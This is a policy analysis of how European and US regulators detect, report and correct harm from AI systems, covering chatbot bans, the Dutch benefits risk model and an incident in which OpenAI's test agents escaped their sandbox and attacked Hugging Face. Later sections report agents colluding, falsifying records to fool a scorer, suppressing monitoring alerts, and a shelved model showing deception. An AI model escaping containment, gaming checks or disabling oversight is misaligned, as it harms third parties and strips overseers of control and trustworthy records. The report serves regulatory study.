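The more serious weakness is that a provider could delay its report by investigating slowly. The 15 days run from when the provider becomes aware of a serious incident, but an event counts as one only if the AI system led to the harm. A provider could therefore claim that it was not aware until it had confirmed the link. The final guidance should rule this out by starting the 15 days when a provider knows of the harm and has a plausible reason to suspect its system. Providers have little excuse for waiting longer, since they can submit an incomplete report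 first.

### Harm that appears only in the totals

A rejected loan applicant cannot tell from one refusal whether the credit score was biased. A single lender may not be able to tell either, and a single hospital may not notice that its software has begun to miss more tumours.

The provider is best placed to combine the lenders' figures, and Article 72 requires it to collect and analyse data on its system's performance throughout its life. This is an advantage over rules that apply only after a visible accident. But to find the bias, the provider also needs to know or estimate which applicants belong to the group. The amended Act allows providers of high-risk systems to process such sensitive data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias.

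Providers must delete the data they used to test for bias once they have corrected the bias, or when the data's retention period ends, if that comes first. This protects applicants' privacy, but it could prevent an authority from repeating the test that showed the fault or checking that the repair worked. To verify a correction, an authority would have to ask for the test before the provider declares the problem solved.

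### Authorities that do not exist yet

Serious incident reports go to national authorities, and member states had until 2 August 2025 to publish contact details for theirs. According to the trade publication Forkast, only nine of the 27 had fully designated their authorities by June 2026, though some of the other 18 may have designated some of theirs. The official text of the July regulation confirms that countries were late but does not give a number.

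The missing authorities will matter more for hiring and education tools, which often have no existing supervisor, than for AI in financial services and medical devices. By default, the Act assigns AI in those two fields to the existing financial supervisors and medical device authorities. If a country has not appointed an authority for hiring tools by December 2027, a provider there could discover that its software rejects disabled applicants and have no authority to report it to.

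Staffing an authority is also harder than naming one. The Act requires each authority to have enough permanent staff who understand AI, data protection, safety and fundamental rights. In its slides, the Commission estimated that the AI Office would need 53 full-time posts for its extra supervisory work under the original proposal, and that the member states would together need 117 to do the same work themselves. Those figures cover only the systems that the proposal assigned to the AI Office. National authorities will need other staff for everything else, including people who can analyse a disputed credit score.

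## How have European authorities stopped or corrected AI systems so far?

European regulators stopped AI systems long before the AI Act gave them a procedure for doing so. The AI Office and national authorities began enforcing the Act on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). By then, regulators had blocked three chatbots, opened a case over a fourth and suspended a face-recognition system at an airport. They relied on laws on personal data, consumer protection and online platforms, so the remedies often had little to do with how well the AI worked.

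### Three chatbots and one Italian authority

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, has been the quickest to act. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data, lets a national authority limit or ban a company's use of people's data. A chatbot cannot answer without using what people type, so banning the use of that data in practice bans the service. The authority can do this without showing that the model is defective.

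The first chatbot on which the Garante used this power was Replika, a "virtual companion" from the US company Luka that can play a friend, therapist or romantic partner. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, says press reports prompted the inquiry. In February 2023 the Garante ordered Luka to suspend the service in Italy, citing risks to children (Insurance Journal's *Italy's Data Watchdog Fines AI Company Replika's Developer $5.6 Million* (2025)). Luka claimed not to admit minors but had no way to check users' ages. In June the Garante suspended the block on condition that Luka add age checks and improve its privacy notice.

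In April 2025, more than two years after the block, the Garante fined Luka €5 million. Its technical checks had found that the new age verification still had several flaws, so it also ordered the company to comply with the GDPR. It opened a separate inquiry into how Luka had trained the underlying model. According to a note on the Garante's announcement, an appeal is pending. IAPP's *Italy's DPA reaffirms ban on Replika over AI and children's privacy concerns* describes the decision as a renewed ban, but the Garante announced only the fine and the order to comply.

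The ChatGPT case began on 20 March 2023, when a bug let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later the Garante's president signed an emergency order against OpenAI. The Garante's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024) lists among the grounds inaccurate information about people and the lack of any age filter on a service meant for users over 13. OpenAI had already patched the bug, so the order dealt mainly with other problems the incident had brought to the regulator's attention.

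OpenAI cut off access from Italy. On 11 April the Garante suspended the ban and gave the company a list of measures to take, including an information campaign in the Italian media by 15 May. The service returned at the end of April. Users had to confirm their age and could fill in a form to object to the use of their data for training. These changes gave people more control over their data but did not make ChatGPT's statements about people more accurate.

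In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million, partly for failing to carry out the campaign. On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026), Rome's civil court, annulled that decision because the Garante no longer had the authority to make it. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT, it had no office in the EU, so every national authority could act against it. In February 2024 the Irish authority recognised OpenAI's new Irish subsidiary and so became the company's "lead authority" across Europe. The court held that the Italian case should have moved to Dublin then, because the Garante had not yet reached a final decision.

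The Garante had argued that it could still punish violations that had ended before February 2024, but the court found no legal basis for treating these violations differently. The court did not rule on whether OpenAI had broken the law. PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15m fine and it wasn't even close* (2026) reports that other countries' authorities had already passed their files to Ireland, which may or may not pursue the matter. OpenAI had challenged only the fine and a second media campaign, so the judgment does not annul the emergency ban of 2023.

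The Garante moved even faster to bar the Chinese company DeepSeek from using Italians' data. It asked DeepSeek for information on 28 January 2025. By the next day, DeepSeek's app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian app stores, as Pollina reported in *DeepSeek blocked on Apple and Google app stores in Italy*. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that the GDPR did not apply to it, an answer the Garante found wholly insufficient.

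On 30 January, two days after it first questioned the company, the Garante ordered DeepSeek to stop processing the data of people in Italy. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) describes the order as definitive and immediate, although the investigation was still open. It also records that registered users could still reach DeepSeek through its website. A company with no European office can ignore such an order more easily than OpenAI could, and DeepSeek seems to have ignored this one.

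### DeepSeek's second and third regulators

In April 2025 AGCM, Italy's competition and consumer authority, opened its own case against DeepSeek. The authority objected that the company did not warn users clearly enough about hallucinations, the false or invented statements that chatbots produce. The existing warning was in English and described answers as "for reference only".

DeepSeek offered commitments, and in December 2025 the AGCM made them binding and closed the case without finding a violation (AGCM, 2025). DeepSeek had 90 days to add a permanent warning in Italian, repeat it in answers on sensitive subjects such as medicine, law and finance, and translate its terms of use. It also promised to reduce hallucinations by filtering its training data, training the model further on specialised questions and answers, and giving it access to current sources.

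This is one of the few European actions that required a company to improve a chatbot's answers. A European who gets the wrong dose of a medicine from DeepSeek should now at least see a reminder to check it. But AGCM's decision does not set a target for the hallucination rate or require an independent test. DeepSeek had to report within 120 days that it had carried out the commitments. If it does not comply, AGCM can fine it up to €10 million, and after repeated failures can suspend its business for up to 30 days.

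AGCM's decision also raises doubts about whether the Garante's order worked. On 10 December 2025, more than ten months after that order, AGCM officials typed questions into DeepSeek and got answers. The company also promised AGCM that it would show its Italian terms to anyone with an Italian internet address, which makes little sense for a service barred from processing Italians' data.

A third regulator, the communications authority AGCom, then claimed the case. It refused to provide the opinion AGCM had requested, arguing that DeepSeek works like a search engine and therefore falls under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. AGCM disagreed, noting that DeepSeek gave a friendly reply to "how are you?" while Google returned links to a song by Dalida. The outcome of this dispute determines whose deadlines and penalties apply when a chatbot fails.

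### Grok and the images on X

In late 2025 and early 2026, people on the social network X could ask Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress anyone in a photograph. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites an estimate that users created and spread at least 23,000 sexual images of children.

Regulators had some warning. In September 2025 the European Commission had asked X about Grok, including its antisemitic posts that summer, according to IT-Online. The Garante had also warned users of such tools, including Grok, that sharing the results could be a crime and a breach of data protection law (Garante's *Relazione sull'attività 2025* (2026)). It gave suppliers only a reminder to design their services to comply with that law.

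The DSA requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the "systemic" risks their services create. On 26 January 2026 the Commission opened a formal case to examine whether X did this for Grok, and whether X sent the Commission a risk assessment before adding features that greatly changed the platform's risks (European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026)). X must also keep its internal records on Grok until at least the end of 2026, according to Brussels Signal's *EC opens formal investigation into Musk's Grok after sexualised pics go viral* (2026).

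The Commission could have imposed interim measures but saw no need for immediate action, because X had been adjusting its filters (heise's *Sexual deepfakes from Grok on X*). In January, X had blocked Grok from undressing real people in images. Pressure from regulators and the public probably led to this change, but X chose the fix, and nobody has published an independent test of it.

As of 3 December 2026, more than ten months after the case opened, the Commission had not announced an outcome. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports had assessed Grok, and that one had classed the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". If a platform can leave a chatbot out of its risk report, the duty to reduce the chatbot's risks has little effect. The Commission could at least rule on whether platforms may do this before deciding on a fine.

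X's earlier DSA case suggests that a final decision could take years. The Commission investigated for two years before fining the company €120 million in December 2025 for deceptive blue checkmarks and other breaches. X went to court, and in September 2026 the US Justice Department applied to support the company (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*).

National authorities have used other laws. Ireland's data protection authority opened an inquiry into the images in February 2026. French prosecutors are treating the affair as a possible crime. According to a report Vergnolle links to, they suspect Musk of encouraging the controversy to raise X's value.

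### The ban that followed

The scandal also changed the AI Act. Spain proposed a ban on AI systems that produce such images while member states were negotiating the 2026 amendments. The Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026) shows that Ireland and Belgium supported the ban. Finland opposed adding new bans because they could delay the rest of the law, and Slovenia warned against duplicating existing rules. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026.

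The final text, in Osborne Clarke's marked-up version, covers apps built to produce these images, but also general image generators. A company may not supply a general image generator that lacks adequate safeguards if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get it to produce such images without significant technical changes. The safeguards must be able to "correct observed or reported misuse", so a provider that ignores reports of misuse could be supplying a banned product, even if it never intended that use.

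The ban does not apply to a teenager who uses AI at home to make a nude image from a classmate's photo, because the Act exempts private users. Such cases have to be handled under criminal law.

Enforcement of the EU's ban on AI "nudification" tools has started slowly. Last week 81 members of the European Parliament complained that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lack a proper framework for enforcing it (The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026)). On 3 December, a day after the ban took effect, nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026). That is too soon to judge the ban, but some of these companies will be hard to reach. In 2025 the Garante ordered a company in the British Virgin Islands to stop processing personal data through one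 such app, Clothoff.

Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed a new ban when it had not enforced its existing rules. She is right about X, which the DSA already required to reduce such risks. But the DSA's risk duties apply only to the largest services, and the ban gives authorities a direct reason to remove small nudification sites.

### Seven years of a Dutch risk model

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, acted against ChatGPT four months after the chatbot launched and against DeepSeek about two weeks after its app came out, when both were already popular and in the news. By contrast, the Dutch tax administration used a risk model for years before most people knew it existed.

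From 2013, the administration's benefits office used the model to decide which applications for childcare benefit its staff should check by hand. The model was trained on earlier applications that officials had marked as correct or incorrect, and it gave each new application a risk score. One input was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Officials received the highest-risk applications without an explanation of the score.

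A check could ruin a family, because the office often demanded the whole year's benefit back if parents had made a small mistake or failed to document part of their own contribution. That could come to tens of thousands of euros. The model was only part of the problem, since human investigators also treated all the parents at some childcare agencies as suspects, and the courts accepted the demands for full repayment until 2019.

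Outsiders gradually exposed the harm. The lawyer Eva González Pérez began contesting cases in 2014, and the national ombudsman criticised the office in 2017. Journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws and two members of parliament then forced the government to hand over documents it had been slow to release. The office stopped using nationality in its risk scores in October 2018. In July 2020, about seven years after the model came into use, the Dutch data protection authority found the use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory. The government resigned over the wider scandal in January 2021.

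Each parent saw only their own demand for money and could easily believe it came from a single mistake, either the office's or their own. The office had all the files and could have compared how often it checked Dutch and foreign applicants, but it also wanted to catch fraud. The same conflict of interest weakens the US rule on government AI.

Compensating the victims has taken years, although removing an input or switching off a model takes very little time. The government offered each recognised victim at least €30,000 and cancelled many debts, but tens of thousands of families had to apply, and officials had to reconstruct each case from old files. Some parents had lost their homes or jobs in the meantime. An order only to stop using the system would have left all the victims in debt.

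### A face scanner at Milan's airport

A newer case was much easier to correct. In 2025 the Garante suspended FaceBoarding, a face-recognition system at Milan's Linate airport. The system kept the biometric data of more than 24,500 passengers in a central archive, and the Garante found that passengers did not have enough control over their data.

Passengers could go back to showing their documents, so the suspension caused them little inconvenience. The objection concerned how the airport stored the data, not how accurately the system recognised faces. A redesigned system that kept each passenger's facial data on their own phone might resolve the objection. Public bodies should keep a manual alternative for any automated system, because an authority will hesitate to switch off a system that people cannot do without.

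### Medical software and a contraceptive app

Medical devices are the main area where European law already treats faulty software as a faulty product. Under a system called vigilance, a manufacturer must report a serious incident to the national authority within 15 days, or sooner in the most serious cases. The AI Act sets very similar deadlines. To reduce the danger, the manufacturer carries out a "field safety corrective action", which can be a software update, a change to the instructions or a recall. It also sends users a notice that describes the problem and what to do about it. The authority reviews the manufacturer's investigation and can require it to do more.

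Manufacturers must also report a significant rise in less serious incidents, even if none of them would need to be reported on its own. This could help detect an algorithm that gets slightly worse for everyone, as long as someone records the errors.

The Swedish app Natural Cycles shows how an authority can test such a suspicion. Its algorithm learns a woman's cycle from her temperature readings and shows her the days on which she could become pregnant. The app is simpler than most of what people now call AI, but it raises the same difficulty. In January 2018, under the device rules then in force, a Stockholm hospital reported that 37 women had sought abortions after becoming pregnant while using the app.

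No contraceptive works every time, so the Swedish Medical Products Agency compared the reported pregnancies with the failure rate the company had stated, about 7% a year in typical use, and found that they matched. It closed the case in September 2018 after the company had made the risk of pregnancy clearer in the app and its instructions. The correction did not change the algorithm, which was reasonable because the algorithm was performing as the company had said it would.

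### Who was fast, and who checked

| Case | First action | Later decision | Outside check of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replika | Block in February 2023, after press reports | Fine 26 months after the block; appeal pending | Garante checked the new age verification and found it deficient |
| ChatGPT | Emergency order 10 days after the leak | Fine after 19 months, annulled in 2026 | No published test |
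| DeepSeek, personal data | Order two days after the first question | No final outcome published | Garante found the website still working on the day of the order |
| DeepSeek, false answers | Binding commitments after eight months | Closed without finding a violation | Company reports to AGCM; no published target |
| Grok on X | Formal case in January 2026, without an order to stop | None after ten months | No published test |
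| Dutch benefits | Nationality dropped from risk scores after about five years | Found unlawful after about seven | Data protection authority investigated |
| Natural Cycles | Review after a hospital's report | Closed after eight months | Agency compared pregnancies with the stated rate |

The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, could act within days because it needed only signs that a company was using data unlawfully. Fines took much longer because they require a full investigation and can be overturned on appeal. An authority should be able to stop a dangerous service before proving its case, as long as it reviews that decision soon afterwards.

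Speed did not guarantee a useful remedy. Several of the changes were notices, forms and age checks, which are easy for a regulator to order and see. The Replika case shows why even these should be tested. Luka had added age checks, but the Garante examined them two years later and found them inadequate.

Having several independent authorities helped Europe detect problems and take the first steps against them. Italy blocked ChatGPT when no other EU country had, and the Dutch data protection authority could criticise the tax administration because it was a separate body. If a single regulator had missed or ignored a problem, no other authority would have been there to correct it.

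When several authorities can act, they may later give conflicting instructions or fight over the same case, as they did over DeepSeek. Giving the power to one lead authority avoids this, but PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026) reports legal scholars' criticism that a company can then influence who judges it by choosing where to open an office. Ireland, where many US technology companies have their European headquarters, has a reputation for slow enforcement. But in August 2024 its data protection authority went to court over X's use of Europeans' posts to train Grok, and within days X agreed to suspend the practice.

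The best compromise would let any national authority order a short emergency stop in its own country and leave the final decision to the lead authority. The GDPR already allows this in urgent cases, for up to three months. But under the DSA, national regulators lose their powers over a suspected breach once the Commission opens a case on it (Politis' *'X' Rated*). If X had loosened Grok's filters again in the spring, no national regulator could have used the DSA to stop it.

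## What happens when a general-purpose AI model causes harm?

European regulators have mostly acted against AI services that people were already using. Harm can also come from the general-purpose model behind such services. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into another company's computers during an internal test that involved no customers. Three American states had passed laws on reporting accidents with the most capable models, but none clearly required OpenAI to report the break-in.

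### The victim noticed first

OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks in an isolated environment, with the filters that normally stop them from hacking switched off. The models worked as agents, programs that carry out many-step tasks without a person directing each step. Some agents escaped onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages although OpenAI meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined the attack. They ran on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that OpenAI had not released.

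Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and disclosed it on 16 July. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI connected the attack with its own test only days after Hugging Face had stopped the attack. By the time OpenAI noticed, someone had already alerted the FBI, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). OpenAI announced the connection on 21 July. The agents accessed five customer datasets. Hugging Face found no effect on the other models, data and apps its customers use (Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026)).

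OpenAI ran the agents and held their logs, so it should have known before anyone else. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that the company acknowledged detecting irregular activity as early as May.

### Who must be told, and how soon

The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Article 55 requires providers of these models to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures without undue delay to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

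The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025 that OpenAI signed, sets reporting deadlines in days, which Article 55 doesn't. A company that follows the code has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The time runs from when the company learns that its model was involved. It must update the report at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and send a final report within 60 days after that.

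California's *SB 53* (2025) covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also file reports, so Hugging Face could have filed one itself.

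A California report has to give only the date, the reason the event qualifies, a plain description and whether the developer was using the model internally. The public cannot request a copy. From January 2027 the emergency office must publish a yearly summary with the companies' names removed.

New York will give developers less time. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, the amended act allows 72 hours to report an incident, counted from when a developer has facts that support a reasonable belief that one occurred. This start date is better than California's because a developer cannot gain time by delaying its conclusion that one occurred. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will receive the reports and can write rules requiring more information after an incident. Illinois will also require reports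 within 72 hours, or 24 if the danger is imminent, according to the Illinois Senate Democrats.

| Rules | Who receives the report | Usual deadline | In force in early December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | 2 to 15 days under the code | Yes, since August 2025, with Commission enforcement since August 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | Yes, since January 2026 |
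| New York, RAISE Act | New office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | No, from 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Emergency management agency and attorney general | 72 hours | No, from 1 January 2027 |
| China, cybersecurity incident rules | Provincial CAC office, for most companies | 4 hours for more serious incidents | Yes, but they are not specific to AI models |

No federal law appears to have displaced the state laws. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* described Congress as deadlocked in August 2026, although the Trump administration was trying to stop states from acting alone. Federal law overrides SB 53 where the two conflict. SB 53 also lets California accept compliance with a federal reporting rule instead of its own, if the federal rule is about as strict or stricter. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier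 AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have in effect set a national standard, because developers of the most advanced models will operate in all of them.

### Why California did not require a report

SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. Three of them require actual harm, meaning that someone has died or been injured, or that a "catastrophic risk" has materialised. A risk is catastrophic if a model could contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage.

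The fourth kind covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. It does not require an injury, and it excludes deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior".

At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, an official at the emergency office, said that the break-in "did not meet the threshold". KQED attributes this partly to an exclusion for safety tests, but that exclusion covers only tests meant to provoke deception, and OpenAI's test was meant to measure hacking. Arnold and Llerena (2026) make the same point in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. They think the condition about catastrophic risk is the hardest to meet, because the break-in injured nobody and did limited financial damage.

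When Arnold and Llerena wrote their analysis in July, the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. In August, METR found that the agents had extensively researched how to falsify their own records. About 7% of the records it evaluated contained some falsification, all of it small in scale. But the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer that they wrongly believed would check their methods, so a lawyer could still argue that they were not trying to escape OpenAI's monitoring.

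The state's reading of the law is therefore defensible, but the law requires developers to determine too much before they first report an incident. To know whether it must report anything, a developer has to decide whether its model was deceptive and whether the risk of catastrophe has risen, which are questions for an investigation. Arnold and Llerena suggest requiring reports of unexpected events, dangerous new abilities and security failures, even if nobody has been hurt.

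A later case may be closer to the fourth kind. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI reported in early October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If OpenAI also reported this to the state, the report is confidential. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said in August that it was "unclear" whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

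The European rules fit the break-in better, because the code of practice lists serious cybersecurity breaches and does not require an injury. Under the code, OpenAI would have had to report by 26 July at the latest, five days after it announced its models' involvement. OpenAI could argue that the AI Act does not apply to testing a model before its release. That argument is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol if OpenAI was already offering it in Europe. The Commission could not have fined OpenAI at the time, because its enforcement powers began about three weeks after the attack.

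China does not appear to have a reporting law specifically for general-purpose AI models. Its 2023 measures on generative AI exclude models that a company is developing but not offering to the public. Its cybersecurity rules could cover a break-in that began in a test, but an intrusion into five datasets might fall below their reporting thresholds.

California already requires hacked companies to disclose data breaches, so the victim of an AI agent can have a duty to tell the public even if the agent's developer does not. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed cases of their models getting into other organisations' systems, and SB 53 did not cover those either.

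On 21 August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing. Its proposal covers conduct that could bypass an outside company's security and compromise that company's confidential information, which would have included the Hugging Face attack. It would not cover agents that take over only the developer's own computers, although OpenAI's agents also compromised parts of its research infrastructure. This omission is hard to justify because a developer that has lost control of its own systems may be unable to stop the next attack on someone else.

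### Investigators by invitation

OpenAI investigated the break-in itself and let outsiders examine part of it. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent six days at the company between 29 July and 16 August. They received more than 1,000 complete records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. METR took no payment, but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000.

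Hugging Face had concluded that the agents were trying to get the answers to their test. METR, an outside group, found that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the scoring worked, which earlier accounts had missed. A company that only hides the answers more carefully would therefore leave the agents with the same reason to attack.

OpenAI limited METR's inquiry to the period from 26 June to 13 July and excluded its own investigation and planned repairs. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though METR says this hid nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report notes. METR also admits that worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in future influenced some of its editing decisions, but it stands by its findings. The NTSB does not depend on Waymo's goodwill in this way when it investigates a robotaxi.

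According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full inquiry needs investigators who can run the models, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. No American law gives a safety investigator that access to a general-purpose model.

State prosecutors, however, can demand evidence. A group of attorneys general wrote to OpenAI in August, and Alabama issued a subpoena later that month (Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026)). California followed on 30 September, and the FTC is running its own inquiry. Unlike METR, these officials can ask when OpenAI learned of the problem and whether it responded properly.

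### California goes to court

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco, accusing it of misleading the public about its safety practices and of testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

The complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but disclosed only 27 publicly. If the figures are right and describe comparable events, OpenAI publicly disclosed at most a third of them. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI developer has identified. It said it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack.

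According to Xinhua, the lawsuit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law (which covers interference with rights that a community shares). Neither law depends on the definitions in SB 53, so the state can claim that OpenAI endangered the public even though another state office found that OpenAI had no duty to report. OpenAI's lawyers will probably cite this apparent inconsistency in its defense.

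The state wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the two OpenAI organisations it is suing. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each organisation, the total would be $400,000. The court might instead count each misled customer as a violation, which would make the total much larger. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged violations, and wants court orders to end the unlawful practices and remove the danger.

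Such orders could force OpenAI to change how it tests its models, but they would come late. California sued four months after the attack and still has to prove its case. At least eight other states were already suing OpenAI over harm ChatGPT allegedly did to users, including by giving dangerous medical advice.

### Who can order a model off the market

In the EU, the Commission can act against the model itself. The AI Office can demand documents and evaluate a model, using outside experts and access to its source code if necessary. Under Article 93, the Commission can then ask the provider to comply with its duties, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

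Article 93 describes these measures as requests, but a provider that ignores one risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office can first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers commitments to address a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Article 93 sets no deadline for these steps, so an uncooperative provider could keep a dangerous model available while the AI Office evaluates it.

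The Commission does not appear to have used the power yet. The Act defines "withdrawal" and "recall" for AI systems but not for models, so the first use will raise the question of what they mean for a model. A recall presumably means switching off access if the model runs on its developer's computers, but it is much less clear what a recall would require if thousands of people have downloaded the model.

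Article 93 would also have been an imperfect response to the July attack. Withdrawing the model from the market would have achieved nothing because it had not been released. The Commission would have had to demand safer testing instead, and OpenAI could again have argued that the Act does not cover tests before release.

No US regulator has a comparable power over general-purpose models. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53, including for breaking its own published safety rules, but the law does not let officials order a model's withdrawal. SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut down their models. SB 53 dropped that requirement, as a California Assembly committee noted in its analysis of a draft. Even the shutdown rule might not have helped in July, since OpenAI could presumably have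 stopped its agents once it knew what they were doing.

Days before the Illinois bill moved forward, President Trump cancelled a plan to let the federal government vet the most advanced models, according to Developments Today's *Illinois is moving to set a state baseline for frontier model oversight*. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, has since called for a national law with mandatory standards and a mechanism for pausing development.

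In China, the CAC can use its powers over services and app stores to act on a model that people reach through an app, but those powers do not appear to include recalling downloaded models.

### Two decisions that no regulator ordered

So far, developers themselves have made the important decisions about their models. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic, and withdrew it within days. In September 2026 it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the model had not met the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model showed more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

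OpenAI caught the second fault much earlier, in tests before release, so it did not have to repair any customer's product. Delaying the release may still have lost the company sales.

Both decisions were made under some outside pressure. Users had complained loudly about GPT-4o, and by September 2026 state prosecutors were investigating OpenAI over the July attack. A company takes an obvious legal risk if it releases a deceptive model while under investigation for losing control of its agents.

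Developers may continue to test or use a model internally after shelving it, so safety also depends on what they do with it inside the company. An unreleased model took part in the attack on Hugging Face. In August, OpenAI paused some internal use of Astra until it had stronger security controls, according to Fortune (2026), and stopped one type of training on its newest models for two weeks.

Voluntary restraint can be fast, but the company sets the standard, runs the tests and decides when the model is good enough. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. Rivals may also choose not to show restraint. One Google DeepMind employee argued that only the leading companies are in a position to slow down, and doubted that xAI would ever do so voluntarily.

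### One model inside many products

A general-purpose model usually reaches people through several companies. For example, the developer sells a software firm access to the model, and the firm adds its own instructions and sells the resulting product to a hospital or a bank. A fault in the model can then appear in hundreds of products with different names, and users may not know that these products share a model.

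Suppose 400 products use the same model, and each answers 500 questions a month about medicines. After an update, the model gives a dangerous answer to one question in 1,000. A typical product would give one such answer every two months, which its maker could easily dismiss as a rare mistake. Together, the products would give 200 a month. Only the developer could see the pattern, and only if its customers report their errors or let it examine their traffic.

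If the developer runs the model on its own computers, it can correct all 400 products at once. Some firms keep using an older version so that their software behaves predictably, and they would have to switch. The correction could also break a product that worked well, because the firm may have spent months adjusting its instructions to suit the faulty version. The firm would then have to test everything again.

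A full withdrawal would be much more disruptive than a correction. For example, a hospital might use a model to draft notes, saving 300 doctors half an hour each per day. If the model were withdrawn overnight, the hospital could probably cope by having doctors write their own notes, but it would lose 150 hours of their time every day until it found a replacement. Replacing a model inside a medical device would take longer, because a significant change can require another FDA review.

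A company that screens job applicants would have to check that the replacement model did not introduce a different bias. A government office that uses the model to answer letters might only build up a backlog. Withdrawing the model would cause the most disruption where an organisation has dismissed the people who used to do the work or has forgotten how to do it without the model.

Regulators should consider the disruption that withdrawing a model would cause, but it doesn't justify leaving a dangerous model in service. An authority could often restrict the dangerous use first, or have the developer restore an earlier version. If only a complete withdrawal would work, the authority may need to give hospitals and other essential users a short period to switch, unless the fault endangers the people they serve. The authority would also have to find those users, but the EU's database of high-risk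 systems has no field for the underlying model.

### Once people have downloaded the weights

None of this works for a model whose weights are on other people's machines. The developer cannot switch off those copies, because they can run without an internet connection or an account with the developer.

Users also modify their copies of a model. They retrain them for a particular task, compress them to fit smaller computers or merge them with other models, then share the results under new names. A host that searched for files identical to the original would miss these modified copies. Users can also remove a model's safety training, and those who do may be the least willing to accept a correction, even though their copies may need it most.

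A developer or an authority can still limit the model's further spread. Microsoft stopped supplying WizardLM 2 within hours, although other people already had copies. Sites such as Hugging Face can remove the model's files, including modified versions that are labelled as based on it. The developer can also warn the cloud companies that run the model for paying customers. This may be the most useful step, since one large cloud company can switch off the model for thousands of businesses that never downloaded it.

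Blocking a developer's own app has limited effect when other people run copies of its models. Italy's order against DeepSeek's chatbot did not affect the copies of DeepSeek's models that people were running elsewhere. Even California state senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, told Mission Local that "the genie is out of the bottle" with open models.

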